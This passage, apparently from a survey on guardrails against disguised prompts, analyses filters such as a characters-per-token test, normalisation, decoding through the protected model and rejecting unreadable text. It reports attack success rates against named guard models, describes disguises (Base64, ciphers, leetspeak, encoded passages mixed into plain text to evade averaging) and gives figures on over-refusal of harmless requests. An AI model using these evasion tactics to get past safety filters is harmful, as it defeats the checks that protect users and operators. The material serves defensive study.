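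A second theorem covers filters that check answers instead of prompts, including filters slower than the language model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that the proof constructs both the language model and the measure of harm. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is easy to build when harmful answers are easy to recognise. The theorem is therefore less relevant to plainly harmful instructions than to advice whose harm appears only later.

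NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, a June 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, describes a separate proof by Apostol Vassilev. He extends Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of mathematical proof to argue that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, but his proof does not show how to find the prompts that succeed. Vassilev recommends updating guardrails continually until finding a new weakness takes more resources than attackers have. Neither proof predicts how many harmful requests a particular filter will miss, so researchers have to measure that.

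### Counting characters per token

A filter can react to disguised text without reading it. *Broken-Token* uses the ratio

$$\mathrm{CPT} = \frac{\text{number of characters}}{\text{number of tokens}}.$$

The ratio of characters to tokens is high for ordinary English and low for encoded text, which breaks into short tokens. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's speech into 128 tokens, for a ratio of 4.8. It splits the equally long Caesar-cipher version into 294 tokens, for a ratio of 2.1. For this tokenizer, the filter flags text with a ratio below 2.92, so it flags only the cipher version.

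The test used about 20,000 English prompts, each in plain form and in five encodings: Base64, a Caesar cipher, leetspeak, reversed text and binary. Across four tokenizers, the filter classified 99.7% to 99.9% of the texts correctly. These figures may be slightly too high, because the same prompts were used to set the thresholds.

With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the filter was 99.6% accurate on equal numbers of plain and Base64 prompts, so it wrongly flagged at most 0.8% of the plain ones. Even a rate this low can matter when encoded prompts are rare. If 100 of 100,000 prompts were encoded, a false-alarm rate of 0.8% would flag about 800 ordinary prompts, eight times the number of encoded ones.

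This filter adds negligible computation because the service has to tokenize the prompt anyway. Filters based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, have to run a model and did not clearly separate plain prompts from encoded ones.

However, the ratio falls sharply for languages such as Chinese and Arabic, so the filter would flag many ordinary requests in them. *Broken-Token* proposes a second check that identifies text in other scripts so that the filter can exempt it. The check uses the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early model trained mostly on English. This tokenizer splits a single Chinese character into several tokens. The exemption could also let disguised Chinese or Arabic requests through, and *Broken-Token* did not test disguises in those languages.

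Averaging over a whole prompt is a weakness here, as it was for probes. Suppose someone adds an encoded passage of 100 characters and 48 tokens to the plain version of the speech. The combined text has 713 characters and 176 tokens, a ratio of about 4.1, so the filter accepts it. *Broken-Token* suggests checking short windows instead, using five tokens as an example. That should catch the encoded passage, but short windows would probably also cause more false alarms, because ordinary text contains runs of short words, numbers and punctuation.

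The filter adds a separate cut-off ratio, above which the service rejects the text. It does not raise *a*, because it does not recognise harm at any ratio. If *a* is 0.3, *b* is 0.6 and the filter rejects everything above 0.4, the vulnerable interval shrinks from 0.3–0.6 to 0.3–0.4. Disguises in ordinary words pass, because "the flightless swimmer of the southern ice" splits into tokens much like any other English phrase.

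### Normalising characters and decoding text

Normalising text means replacing unusual characters with their standard equivalents before a filter reads it. This raises *a* for disguises that change only the appearance of letters. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of security for automated payments, lists which disguises its input scanner can handle.

| Disguise | Does the scanner catch it without a decoding step? |
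|---|---|
| Look-alike Greek or Cyrillic letters | Yes |
| Invisible characters | Yes |
| Full-width letters | Yes |
| Base64 | No |
| URL encoding, as in "%20" for a space | No |
| An identifier split across several fields | Partly |

Normalisation works when each strange character has one obvious replacement. A normaliser can replace a Cyrillic letter in an English word with the Latin letter it resembles, and it can delete invisible characters. This approach fails on Base64, which regroups the data behind the text, so its characters do not correspond one to one to the original letters. A letter-substitution cipher keeps that correspondence but uses ordinary letters, so a normaliser without the key leaves them unchanged.

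Normalisation can also damage harmless text. Replacing every Cyrillic look-alike with a Latin letter would garble genuine Russian. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) includes the harmless test request "What is the logistics status of order A7B3D?", and reading its digits as leetspeak would turn the order number into "AtBeD".

A filter can decode Base64 and URL encoding if it recognises them. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) searches a prompt for patterns typical of known encodings, decodes what it finds and labels the result before passing it to a small classifier. Pattern matching can mistake an ordinary word such as "does" for Base64, because Base64 uses the same characters. If someone has applied two encodings, the filter must keep scanning and decoding until the text stops changing. These steps do not help with an encoding that the filter's developers did not anticipate.

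### Decoding with the protected model

A filter can check a request in an unfamiliar encoding if the language model decodes it first. *Blind, Not Weak* tested this with five filters on two open vision-language models. The language model transcribed any text in an image and restated the request in plain words, and the filter checked the restatement. In a stricter version, the filter also checked the undecoded text.

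The test used 100 harmful requests in eleven disguises, five in text and six in images, and a request counted as a success if any disguise worked. It also used 300 harmless requests, in text and image form, from a benchmark of prompts that models tend to wrongly refuse. Each cell in the table gives the ASR for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then the share of harmless requests that either the filter or the language model refused.

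| Filter | Filter alone | With decoding | With decoding and the extra check |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77% / 48% | 68% / 62% | 43% / 83% |
| Qwen3Guard | 75% / 49% | 68% / 62% | 50% / 83% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84% / 65% | 71% / 59% | 63% / 85% |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 66% / 29% | 78% / 33% | 49% / 36% |
| ThinkGuard | 79% / 44% | 81% / 47% | 58% / 62% |

Without a filter, the ASR was 89% and the language model refused 26% of the harmless requests. The extra check lowered the ASR for every filter but also increased refusals of harmless requests. None of the 30 combinations of filter, language model and method brought the ASR down to 40%. Adding a defence that paraphrases the prompt several times and takes a vote lowered the ASR to 30% in one case, but the system then refused 84% of harmless requests.

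Ordinary users would probably get fewer refusals, because the harmless requests came from a deliberately difficult set. The attack success rates are for someone who can try all eleven disguises, and the average for a single disguise was about a quarter as high.

Giving both filters the same text transcribed from images helped them block far more harmful images, but WildGuard also blocked many more harmless ones. LlamaGuard-3's block rate rose by 70 percentage points for harmful images and by only nine for harmless ones. WildGuard's rose by 84 and 69 points, respectively.

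Decoding can also remove evidence of harm. LlamaGuard-3 blocked 94% of requests hidden in computer code when it checked the code, but only 21% after the language model had restated them in prose. This explains why its ASR rose from 66% to 78% with decoding, and why it fell again when the filter also checked the earlier text. A defence can therefore raise *a* for one disguise while lowering it for another.

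The method made 2.2 times as many calls to the language model as a filter alone and took 1.9 times as long, but it gives the filter some of the language model's reading ability, so recognition depends more closely on recovery. The theorem still applies because the method relies on the language model to describe each prompt accurately. *M*′ could describe a prompt as harmless and then carry out the hidden request.

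### Rejecting whatever the filter cannot read

Most disguises in actual use look strange, so a filter may be able to block them without decoding them, by rejecting any text it cannot interpret. The theorem still holds, because the prompts in its proof look like ordinary innocent prompts, which this policy would let through.

Rejecting text that the filter doesn't understand works only if the filter can detect when it has failed to understand. It can do this with Base64, which is obviously not English. But it can read every word of an indirect request or a passage of formal logic and still miss the meaning, and it would then confidently accept the text.

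Marinov and Fitzgerald describe a general version of the policy, in which a classifier may abstain when it is unsure. It should seldom abstain on ordinary inputs, and on any other input it should either be right or abstain. One method is to abstain whenever two possible rules fit all the training examples but disagree about the new input. This can make the classifier abstain far too often. Suppose the possible rules include, for every text, a rule that only that text is harmful. If all the training examples are harmless, the classifier can find two rules that disagree about any new text, so it will abstain on all of them.

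Strict filtering has a practical drawback because people also send encoded or odd-looking text for harmless reasons. *SingGuard-NSFA* includes requests to decode a short Base64 greeting, explain why URLs contain "%20" and help with pronouncing Chinese written in Latin letters. A strict filter might refuse all of these, just as the Claude 3 Haiku filter in the letter-mapping test blocked almost every harmless request.

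Suppose that, of the requests a filter rejects as unreadable, a share *p* would otherwise have produced harmful help and a share *q* would have produced a useful harmless answer. If *H* is the cost of one harmful answer and *C* is the cost of one lost useful answer, rejection is worthwhile when

$$pH > qC.$$

If rejecting 1,000 requests prevents one harmful answer and 300 useful ones, the policy makes sense only when the harmful answer would do more harm than the 300 useful ones would do good. That may be true of help with a biological weapon but not of a rude joke.

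Both *p* and *q* are small above *b*, where the language model cannot read the text either. Rejecting such text prevents little harm, but harmless users lose little because they would not have received a useful answer. Most of the benefit and most of the loss to harmless users therefore come from rejecting text that the language model can read and the filter cannot. As language models improve, more harmless encoded text falls into this range, so the same policy denies harmless users more useful answers.

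How much rejecting unreadable text hurts legitimate users also depends on the service. A shop's chatbot can reject Base64 with little harm, since customers have almost no reason to send it. A programming assistant receives encoded data all the time, and a general chatbot that rejects whatever its filter handles poorly will turn away people who write in less common languages.

Asking the user to restate the request in plain words reduces the burden on most harmless users, who lose only a little time. Someone with a harmful request would have to reveal it to the filter or give up. Asking for a restatement doesn't help when the question is about the encoded text itself.

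*ClawGuard* (2026), a defence for AI agents that use software tools, takes another middle course by asking the user to approve any command that is moderately or heavily obfuscated. This suits attacks that arrive through a web page or document, because the user is then the intended victim. It would not stop users who disguise their own harmful requests, since they could approve the commands themselves.

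A service could also use the characters-per-token test to choose which requests to decode and screen. If the test flagged 2% of requests, the average number of calls to the language model would rise by about 2.4%, instead of the 120% increase from decoding everything. Harmless encoded requests would then have a chance of passing, but requests disguised in ordinary words would never reach the decoding step.
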